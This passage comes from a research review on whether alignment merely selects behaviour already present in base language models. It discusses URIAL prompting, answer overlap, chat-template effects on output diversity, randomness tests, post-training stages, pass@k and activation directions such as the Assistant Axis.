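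The follow-up scores are low partly because every example in the prompt stops after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The best prompt of this kind reached 6.71, a point below the aligned model. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. When the researchers searched for the best examples to add, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first answer, compared with 8.27 for the aligned model.

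Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's apparent success came from the decoding settings. The original study used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated words. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first answer, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The unprompted base model got much worse at higher temperatures. With URIAL, its scores stayed nearly level across settings, except when sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1. The aligned model did well under all the settings.

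This is indirect evidence about entropy, since random sampling harms a model's output less when the model puts less probability on bad tokens. It suggests that three examples remove much of the probability that the base model puts on bad tokens, but leave more in the tail of the distribution than alignment does. Measuring BF with and without the URIAL prompt would test this directly.

The examples seem to work mainly by showing what an answer looks like. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.99 with three questions and their answers, and 6.94 with the answers alone. It scored 5.90 with the questions alone, below the 6.52 it reached with no examples. Attaching each answer to the wrong question lowered the score to 5.04, so the model does use the pairing when it sees both questions and answers.

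In 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues included URIAL among the prompts in their shortest programs for SmolLM3 and OLMo 3, but the gains were small compared with what fine-tuning data or extra weights could add. Base models also differ by family. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that Qwen3 base models already write orderly answers with numbered steps, while Llama-3 base models often repeat the prompt or keep returning to generic definitions. A prompt therefore has less to change in Qwen3, and close agreement between its prompted base and aligned models may reflect the base model's training as much as the prompt's effect.

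### Comparing whole answers

A high score for quality doesn't show that a prompted base model gives the same answers as the aligned model. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the content of the answers in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They used 434 short questions on disputed subjects (ConflictingQA) and 50 open-ended requests from LIMA's data, such as for advice on time management. For each one, they drew five answers at a temperature of 0.5 from the 7B Llama 2 base model, from the same model with the URIAL prompt, and from Llama 2 Chat.

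They measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of distinct word stems the answers share by the number that occur in either. If one answer has the stems "tea", "warm" and "morning" and another has "tea", "cheap" and "morning", they share two of four stems and score 0.5.

The average overlap between answers to the same disputed question was 0.17 for the base model, 0.23 for the base model with URIAL and 0.36 for the chat model. For the open-ended requests, the averages were 0.11, 0.24 and 0.34. The prompt made the base model's answers more alike, closing about a third of the gap with the chat model on the disputed questions and over half on the open-ended ones.

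Lake and colleagues argue that this loss of variety is mostly harmless. They had GPT-4 rate how much of the information in each base answer a chat answer covered, and separately how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, such as one that was a block of data in a programming format. The chat model also made most of the points in the helpful base answers.

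The chat model could cover so much because it wrote 412 words per answer to the disputed questions, while the base model wrote 37. A single chat answer often combined points that the base model made only across several samples.

Lake and colleagues found a similar change in the positions that answers took. They used GPT-4 to sort answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no". The chat model answered "both" much more often and took the same position more consistently. They describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer presents a range of reasonable views. The URIAL prompt also made the base model's positions more consistent, so at least some of this change comes with the assistant's style.

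This account is convincing for questions that call for information, where a survey of the arguments is usually better than a random yes or no. It is less convincing when the model has to choose one answer. An answer that merges every possibility doesn't help a user who wants a name for a character or a plan for one free evening. Even on the disputed questions, a rise in "both" changes how often the model takes a side, and some readers would count that as a change in substance.

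The second half of the study tested how closely the base model could imitate the chat model. The researchers gave it increasingly informative prompts and compared five of its answers with one from Llama 2 Chat. For the disputed questions, the overlaps were:

| What the prompt contained | Closest of five answers | Average of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| URIAL with answers written by people | 0.24 | 0.20 |
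| URIAL with answers from the chat model | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| The chat model's answers to the three most similar questions | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| URIAL with chat answers and summaries, including a summary of the target answer | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Pairs of the chat model's answers overlapped by 0.36 on average. On the open-ended requests, the figure was 0.34 for the chat model and 0.33 for the base model with the summary prompt. Lake and colleagues conclude that a base model can produce answers as similar to an aligned model's answers as the aligned model's answers are to each other, and that current alignment captures the useful part of the base model's behaviour without extending it.

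The numbers support a weaker claim, because the benchmark of 0.36 is an average while 0.31 is the closest of five attempts. Using the closest attempt makes sense for testing whether the base model can come close at all, but the average of 0.25 is fairer for comparing distributions.

The best prompt included GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to the same question, so the base model only had to write it out in the right style. The result shows that the base model can express the content of the aligned model's answer, but not that it would have produced the same content without the summary.

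In the study's full results, Mistral Instruct, an aligned model from a different company, had an average overlap of 0.21 with Llama 2 Chat on the disputed questions, and 0.25 for the closest answer. The Llama 2 base model with the ordinary URIAL prompt had overlaps of 0.20 and 0.24. By this measure, the prompted base model was no closer to its own chat version than an unrelated assistant was, as expected if the prompt conveys a general assistant style and little that is specific to Llama 2 Chat.

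Word overlap is a crude measure, however, and differences in length lower the score. An answer with 100 word stems can score at most 0.5 against one with 200, even if the longer answer contains all 100. URIAL's answers averaged about half the length of the chat model's. When GPT-4 instead rated how well answers matched in content and format, on a scale from 0 to 2, the best prompts averaged 1.40 on the disputed questions and 1.73 on the open-ended ones. Lake and colleagues tested only 7B models and two sets of English questions, and note that larger or more heavily aligned models could behave differently.

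### Simple changes that make a base model follow instructions

Hewitt and colleagues looked for the smallest change that makes a base model follow instructions. They compared each version's answers with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA's data. An AI judge picked the better answer in each pair, with a correction for length, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Untuned Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons.

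The researchers first fine-tuned the base model, Llama-2-7B, on LIMA's answers with the instructions removed. The resulting model still won 43.3% of comparisons, seemingly because the base model can already match answers to instructions. Given an instruction, the base model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a good answer to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model rarely showed this ability because other continuations, such as further questions, were more probable than either answer.

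Training on quite different material also worked to some extent. Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons after fine-tuning only on school mathematics problems, and 22.9% after fine-tuning only on poems. The poetry model replied in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. But a model trained on chess games answered almost everything with chess moves and won 2.1% of comparisons.

The most striking test involved no training. The researchers wrote three rules that adjust the probability of each token as the base model writes:

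- The token that ends the answer becomes steadily more likely as the answer gets longer.
- Fifteen tokens become more or less likely by a fixed amount throughout. For instance, "I", "We" and "Should" become less likely, because the base model often used them to start a mistaken refusal.
- Every token that has already appeared in the answer becomes less likely.

Each rule gives a token w a score, and r(w, x) is the sum of these scores after the text x. The combined model is

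p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × exp(r(w, x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A score of +4 multiplies a token's odds against an unscored token by e⁴, or about 55. The formula has the same form as the optimum of reward training, with a score for each token in place of the reward for a whole answer.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. It won 10.4% without the rule about ending, 14.3% without the penalty on repetition, and 16.3% without the fifteen fixed changes. None of the rules refers to the instruction, so the base model must be what connects the answer to the request. This is good evidence that the ability to follow instructions exists before alignment.

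The result is also modest in absolute terms, because the model still lost about three in four comparisons with a model fine-tuned on only about a thousand examples. The researchers tuned the rules by hand on a separate set of requests. They always took the most probable token, so the test doesn't show whether the rules would make the output more predictable under sampling. The result also doesn't imply that ordinary alignment makes an equally simple change.

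Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is simple. A language model passes text through many layers to produce a vector h, and its last layer multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for every token. They kept the base model's earlier layers fixed and trained only an addition to W, so the scores became (W + ΔW)h. They trained it to match the aligned model's distribution at each step, which kept out knowledge from other sources. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever can be learned by changing only this last layer.

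They tested the result on harmful and toxic prompts, on school mathematics (GSM) and on TruthfulQA, which checks whether answers are true and informative. The scores for the last two were:

| Llama-2 version | GSM, 7B | GSM, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base with URIAL | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
| Base with new last layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
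| Aligned | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

On the harmful and toxic prompts, the new last layer did as well as full alignment, reducing bad answers to zero for both model sizes. On average, it recovered 58% of alignment's gain on GSM and 78% on TruthfulQA. URIAL recovered less, particularly for the 7B model, where it achieved almost none of the gain in mathematics.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models by token position. The new layer brought the KL divergence close to zero in about the first ten tokens, where the base and aligned models differed most, but a clear gap remained later in the answer. In a problem about the price of pastries, for example, the base model added three prices without multiplying by the quantities. With the new last layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and worked out $204, $160 and $330 correctly, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The aligned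 model got the sum right. Reproducing the orderly layout greatly improved the base model's method but didn't fix its arithmetic.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit "superficial" to what a linear layer can express. When they trained only the last layer of OLMo 3 7B on GSM8K, the program was neither short nor accurate compared with their other methods. In Llama-2-7B, that layer has about 131 million weights, so changing it alone can still add a lot of information, while a short prompt can affect every layer. Whether Chen and colleagues' method captures a part of alignment therefore doesn't show how complex that part is.

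Their definition also depends on where in the network the change is made, not on which probabilities it preserves. If the vector h already encodes that someone has asked for a morning drink, a new last layer can raise the score of "tea" and lower that of "coffee". This would count as superficial knowledge, even though it reverses the base model's ranking of two answers that both sound like an assistant.

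## Whether aligned models keep the base model's range of answers

A prompt or an opening can make a base model answer more like an aligned one. Researchers have also changed an aligned model's context to see whether the base model's variety comes back. If alignment has only made assistant-style replies more probable, a context that doesn't call for an assistant should bring back many of the other kinds of text.

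Recovery of this kind would fit the selection view but not prove it. Training could have changed the odds of tea against coffee from 60:40 to 95:5 inside the chat format and left them unchanged outside it. Removing the format would then restore the old odds, even though training had reshaped the model in the format people use. Failure to recover the old odds would also be ambiguous, because a heavily trained model may treat almost any prompt as a request to an assistant.

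### Removing the chat template

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five aligned models the same instructions with each model's full chat template and without any role markers or special tokens. They used nine tasks, including everyday questions, story completion, news writing and book recommendations. For six of the tasks, they sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9.

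To measure variety, a second network turned each response into a vector that represents its meaning. The diversity score is the average of one minus the cosine between two such vectors, so it is zero when all the responses have the same vector. The scores for a set of explanatory questions (ELI5) and a set of short stories (ROCStory) were:

| Model | Questions, template | Questions, bare | Stories, template | Stories, bare |
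|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Across all tasks, the bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama 3 on building sentences from given concepts, Tulu on travel recommendations, and Qwen on news and books.

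Yun and colleagues then tested two intermediate formats on three of the models. One, a fake template, kept the layout of a chat but replaced the special tokens with meaningless strings. The other dropped the tokens and kept only the plain words "user:" and "assistant:". The fake template increased variety only a little. The plain labels increased it somewhat more, but still gave much less variety than the bare instruction. The loss of variety evidently doesn't depend on the exact tokens used in training. Even a badly marked-up conversation identifies the kind of text, much as "Sure," does in a base model.

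The template also lowers entropy when the model's weights stay the same. The researchers tracked next-token entropy over 50 steps for 128 instructions and found that it was lower with the template than without it. Since Yang and colleagues measured their aligned models inside chat templates, the template probably accounts for some of the two- to fivefold gap in BF that they found between base and aligned models.

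Other ways of restoring variety worked less well. Raising the temperature helped less with the template than without it. Adding a request to be creative inside the template raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's diversity on one set of story prompts only from 0.33 to 0.34. The bare instruction gave 0.48. The same request more than halved the entropy of the model's book recommendations, but it made travel recommendations more varied than the bare instruction did.

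Yun and colleagues didn't measure the diversity of the base models, so their experiment can't show how much of the original range came back. Their benchmark scores give a hint. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.2-3B on instructions in a chat template, then tested it with and without that template:

| Benchmark | Base model | Tuned, bare instruction | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.2% | 23.9% | 39.4% |
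| IFEval (exact instructions) | 18.0% | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6% | 30.5% | 16.5% |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 9.2% | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| WSC273 (pronouns) | 81.7% | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.1% | 48.8% | 48.7% |

On every benchmark except MMLU, the tuned model without its template scored closer to the base model than to itself with the template. Removing the template erased the gain from fine-tuning in mathematics and reversed most of the loss in factual recall. The model seems to have largely gone back to behaving like its base, although models with equal scores can still give different answers. This model had only supervised fine-tuning, and the effects of companies' full post-training may be harder to undo this way.

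Some of the variety gained by removing the template may come from giving the model an unfamiliar prompt format. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on instructions without a template, so that bare prompts matched its training. If the template were the whole cause, this model should have been as varied as the templated model was on bare prompts. It was more varied on the two question-answering tasks, but on ROCStory it scored 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the templated model with its template and 0.47 without it. Only about a third of the ROCStory difference remained when the prompt format was familiar.

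A fuller experiment would also test the base model in the chat template. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests base and aligned models in both plain and chat formats on decisions that follow a dialogue. Measuring the diversity of answers in all four combinations would show how much of the loss comes from the weights and how much from the template.

### An assistant-style opening for metaphors

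Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, came close to directly testing the effect of putting the same assistant-style words before every answer. They had three base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and similar sentences about nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, and collected 100 completions for each topic. In one condition, they added "Sure! Happy to help." at the start.

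In all three models, completions were more alike after the assistant-style opening than after the plain sentence or after three well-known metaphors given as examples. With the opening, 87% of Llama 3.1 8B's metaphors for time used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3 7B's and 76% of Qwen3 8B's used a thief. With the plain sentence, Llama's images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. The effect was weaker for other topics. For nostalgia, the most common image appeared in only 30% of Llama's metaphors and 16% of Qwen3's.

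This is some of the best evidence that a short opening narrows what a base model writes about as well as its style, since nothing in "Happy to help" suggests a river. The experiment covers one task and five topics, limits each answer to 30 tokens, and has no control opening of the same length.

The opening did not reliably lead to the same images as fine-tuning, however. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the LIMA data with some metaphors added. In one version, the added examples included one food metaphor for each of the five topics, and the model mostly ignored them. Its favourite images were:

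| Topic | Base model with the opening | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | river (48%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | photograph (46%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (20%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | map (34%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | window (13%) |

The two models agree on only two of the five topics. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model contains several sets of converging associations, and that different prompts or training data bring out different sets. If so, both models could be selecting from the same base distribution and still favour different answers. But almost any newly favoured answer would then count as selection.

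To test how far training data can change which metaphors a model produces, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor per topic to the fine-tuning data. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most frequent, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the outputs. The sixth most frequent image reached only 1% to 12%, and the model didn't learn the food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the claim that it can't introduce convergence, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies. An improbable answer needs more training than a probable one, but developers' datasets are large enough to provide it.

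### Asking for several answers, or for a different view

An aligned model can still give many of its less likely answers when asked directly. In Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from 2025, the model writes several responses with a probability for each, and a program then draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. It attributes the lack of variety in ordinary sampling to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text.

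Asking for probabilities may add little to the range of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers on a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possible answers with probabilities and 92.4% without them, while GPT-4o covered 87.2% with them and 92.8% without. In both cases, most of the coverage probably comes from listing the answers together, because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them.

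A list therefore shows which answers the model can produce, but not that it would produce them in the base model's proportions. It also restores only some of the variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that sampling several responses in a shared context raised the variety of meanings but did not close the gap between base and post-trained models. Post-trained models also became less varied as they grew larger, while base models did not. Models trained on more post-training examples had less varied output.

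Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tracked this loss of range during training. They distinguish a model's default answer from its steerability, its ability to take another view when prompted. A model that recommends meat recipes by default but switches when told the user is vegan has a narrow default and good steerability.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always rewarding one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't specify a view. Their ability to take the other side when instructed declined more gradually. It also declined in free-form answers, but later, and some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing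 option could still argue for it.

Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view. Where steering had failed, the models usually failed this test too, so few of the steering failures were cases where a model could identify the requested answer but did not give it. Fine-tuning the models on these questions alone restored much of their steerability and left their default answers mostly unchanged.

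Light training in this experiment worked much as the selection view predicts. It changed the models' default, but the context could still override it. After heavy training, the context no longer overrode the default, which doesn't fit that view. Even then, the models were easy to repair, which suggests that they had not lost all the relevant knowledge. Unlike ordinary post-training, the training was deliberately one-sided, and GPT-4.1 mini had already been post-trained before the experiment began.

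### Random numbers, games and poems

A narrow range of answers can be an improvement if the missing answers were bad, but not when a user asks for a random number, because the correct distribution is known and every number is equally good. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four aligned models made from each. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers from it.

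The aligned models strongly favoured 7, which Llama-Instruct gave most of the time. By a standard measure, they were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models were. Adjusting the temperature didn't remove this bias. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, by a much smaller margin, so alignment seems to have exaggerated an existing preference here. In the pair of models that Janus tested, by contrast, the favourite number changed from 42 to 97.

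If alignment only selects the assistant's style, there is no obvious reason for 7 to become more likely, because all eleven numbers suit an assistant equally well. A defender of selection could reply that people also favour 7 when they try to be random. A base model should then favour 7 too when it continues text in which a person picks a number, and alignment might only have made that kind of text more likely. Giving the base model an assistant-style opening before it picks a number would help settle this.

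When West and Potts asked models for ten numbers at once, the totals became more even. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four aligned models were closer to uniform than the base model, but they got there by avoiding repeats. Their most common sequence had no repeated number, while the base models and a true random generator most often had three repeats. Ten truly random draws from eleven numbers contain no repeat only about once in 650 tries. Any list of answers can likewise look more varied than separate samples without reproducing the distribution behind them.

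Being predictable also has a cost in games. West and Potts had the models play against a program that could see the probabilities of their next move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Rock, paper, scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only (Tulu) | −21.3 | 6.2 |
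| With DPO (Tulu) | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Full post-training (Tulu) | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best but was still far from random. Supervised fine-tuning alone made performance much worse in hide and seek, and preference training worsened it further in both games.

A small poetry contest suggests one reason preference training narrows a model's range of answers. Human judges compared four-line poems on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the judges' overall favourite on one, and the most pleasant on none. Across the poems, overall preference rose with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). A reward model trained on such judgements would be unlikely to score unusual poems higher.

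Fine-tuning can also make models better at producing random answers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw samples from distributions described in the prompt. For every model, the worst prompt wording after training gave better results than the best wording before it. So whether fine-tuning destroys a model's randomness depends on what developers train it on.

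### Which stage of training narrows the output

Yang and colleagues measured BF after each stage of post-training on a short-story writing task. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, supervised fine-tuning lowered BF by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering BF by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. In a third set of models, from the RLHFlow project, supervised fine-tuning reduced BF from 4.05 to 2.35, and adding either DPO or PPO reduced it further to 2.17.

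In that last case, supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 87% of the fall in entropy per token. An iterative form of DPO, which keeps collecting preferences on the model's newest outputs, avoided some of the further loss. Yang and colleagues suggest that new outputs expose the model to answers that a fixed set of comparisons would miss.

If these measurements followed the study's usual procedure, the base models had no chat template and the later checkpoints did. The drop that Yang and colleagues attribute to supervised fine-tuning would then include the effect of adding the template, which can be large, judging by the experiments of Yun and colleagues. The further drop after DPO would not include this effect, since the models before and after DPO both used the template.

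*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) is a larger study that compares the meanings of answers instead of measuring their entropy. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to stories and contested political topics. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and, like Yun and colleagues, measured semantic diversity by the average distance between the answers' vectors.

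Olmo 3 has three lines of post-trained models. The Think models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, from about 2.3 million examples produced by two other models. The Instruct models start from the first Think checkpoint and then train on direct answers from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The changes in diversity, as a percentage of the base model's, were:

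| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct model, whose figure is −38, started from a Think checkpoint that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Training on the broader data raised its diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to the data, because both went through the same kinds of training. The Think models had little diversity left for DPO to remove, while the Instruct models had plenty. The two lines also had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the data.

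Fortier and colleagues also found that most of the convergence had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 models. The answers to most requests were already very similar at that point, and later stages made them only slightly more so. The set of requests with the most uniform answers changed little from one stage to the next.

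Olmo 3's answers narrowed far more in meaning than in wording. By a measure that counts clearly different answers, the base model gave about 3.4 in 16 attempts and the final models gave about 1.8. The variety of word sequences stayed level or rose. Stories from the Think line became more varied in wording, with lexical diversity rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but more alike in meaning, with semantic diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

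Alignment sometimes makes wording less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) grouped answers by shared word pairs and found that ten answers to a TruthfulQA question fell into an average of 9.26 groups for the base model Qwen3-14B and 3.58 for its aligned version. Which kind of variety remains after alignment seems to depend on the model, the task and the measure.

Branching factor (BF) may miss a loss of variety in meaning. At a temperature of 0.6, Yang and colleagues found almost the same BF in a 70-billion-parameter base model and its aligned version. At the same temperature, the Olmo base model's answers were nearly three times as far apart in meaning as the final model's. The two results don't conflict, because the models and prompts differ.

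### Suppressing the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models' answers uniform. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models had to answer directly. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems, but semantic diversity stayed about the same on nearly every task. The largest increase in diversity they mention, in story writing, was 0.046, compared with the 0.34 that the Think line had lost.

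Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the weights and that changes at inference time can't reverse it. The first claim is well supported for the reasoning step. The second goes too far, because they removed the reasoning but kept the chat template. The empty reasoning section also marks the text as an assistant's output, so the model is still prompted to write like an assistant. When Yun and colleagues changed the template, variety often rose substantially. Running the Olmo 3 checkpoints on instructions without the chat template would show whether their lost variety can return in the same way.

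### Removing wrong answers or narrowing correct ones

Some of the variety lost in alignment consisted of answers with no value. Lake and colleagues argue that alignment mostly filters out unhelpful answers, and Karouzos and colleagues measured this effect on six tasks whose results a program can check. They calculated the loss of diversity among all answers, then among correct answers only.

Suppose the average distance between a base model's answers is 0.30 overall and 0.20 among the correct ones, and both averages are 0.10 for an aligned model. Diversity has then fallen by 0.20 overall and by 0.10 among correct answers, so half of the loss comes from removing wrong answers and half from a narrower range of correct ones.

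In Olmo 3, the share of the loss of diversity that remained among correct answers was 83.4% on IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on the programming task MBPP, and under 10% on HumanEval. The high figure for IFEval makes sense because its checks cover only requirements such as length or format. Two essays can meet the same word limit and say completely different things, so the checks don't favor either one. On HumanEval, the Think model's correct programs resembled one another on measures of code structure, so the low figure there may understate the narrowing.

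The narrowing makes it less useful to ask a model the same question several times. Majority voting, a common technique, takes the most frequent of several answers. With 16 answers per problem, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points for the base model and by 0.4 for the final Think model. Most of that difference arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model without its reasoning. The Think model's correct answers were half as varied as the RL-Zero model's.

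On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. When most of a model's answers to a question repeat the same misconception, voting selects it.

### Whether reinforcement learning only reweights old solutions

The same disagreement between selection and reshaping runs through research on reasoning models. Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards only makes a model find more often the solutions it could already find. Others hold that it teaches new ones. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

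pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can make a model more reliable on a single attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never, so its average accuracy on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. With 32 attempts per problem, though, the base model solves about 97% of the problems on average, and the trained model solves 50%.

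Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that found this kind of reversal, with base models overtaking the trained ones when both had many attempts. Yang and colleagues cite a related argument by Wu and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement-style training on a fixed set of data keeps a model close to its starting point. The finding in *The Invisible Leash* that trained models solved few new problems is consistent with this argument.

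The Olmo 3 results from 2026 fit the view that post-training mostly adds reliability, at least on easy problems. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56% of the time on one attempt and the Think model 93%, but with 16 attempts every model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems. With so few problems left unsolved, GSM8K is a poor test of whether post-training also added new abilities.

Two post-trained models can also switch rank when allowed more attempts. On HumanEval, the Think model scored higher than the Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with 16 attempts (95.7% to 98.2%).

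Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the lost range. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity, although this is partly because the training changed them less. They scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, close to the base model's 56%. The kind of reward also mattered. A model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the diversity, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

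Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions can narrow a model's range of answers even without reinforcement learning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studied how models choose between methods and found that a varied dataset was not enough to prevent this. With the same total variety in the training data, a model could keep most of its range if it saw several good solutions to individual problems, but increasingly settle on a few methods if the variety existed only across the dataset as a whole.

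## Whether base models contain internal directions that alignment uses

Comparing outputs shows how much alignment narrows a model's answers, but not what changes inside the network. If pre-training created something like an "assistant" setting, which a short opening turns on for one answer and alignment keeps on, that would explain how alignment could select behavior the base model had already learned. Researchers have looked for such settings by comparing the activations of base and aligned models.

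### Two meanings of "subspace"

The claim that an aligned model uses a "subspace" of what its base model learned can be about texts or about activations. For texts, "subspace" means the set of continuations that hold most of the probability. BF measures the size of that set at an average step. In the nudging experiment, BF fell faster after a small aligned model's words than after the base model's own.

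Each layer of a transformer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, at every token. In GPT-2 medium, this vector has 1,024 entries. A direction is a vector with the same number of entries, and a few directions together span a subspace of the activation space.

Neither kind of subspace implies the other. Suppose a model's next word must be "tea" or "coffee", and moving its activations along a single line changes the difference between the two words' scores from −3 to +3. At either end of the line, one word has a probability of 95% and the entropy is 0.19 nats. In the middle, both have 50% and the entropy is 0.69 nats. The entropy changes more than threefold even though the activations stay on one line. Yang and colleagues measured only probabilities, so their results describe texts rather than the geometry of activations.

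### How researchers find and test a direction

The usual method is to subtract one average from another. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used it to find a direction for truthfulness. They gave models true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones. They recorded the activations h(s) at the last token of each statement s and calculated

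t = (average of h(s) over true statements) − (average of h(s) over false statements)

Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the two groups have in common. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction t is (2, 0). Differences other than truth also remain, so if the true statements were also longer, t would partly encode length.

A network can contain information that has no effect on its output. To test whether a direction has an effect, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs (h becomes h + αt). They can compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length, since any large enough vector will disturb the output.

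Researchers compare directions from two models by calculating the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions usually have a cosine between −0.06 and 0.06, so even 0.3 is far from chance. The comparison makes sense for a base model and its aligned version because post-training starts from the base model's weights. Researchers can also test whether a direction transfers by taking it from one model and using it to steer the other.

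### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the assistant character. They had aligned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultants and tutors to ghosts and bards. For each role, they combined five sets of instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. A judge model removed the answers that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

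They analysed these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the next most variation, and so on. It took four components to explain 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama.

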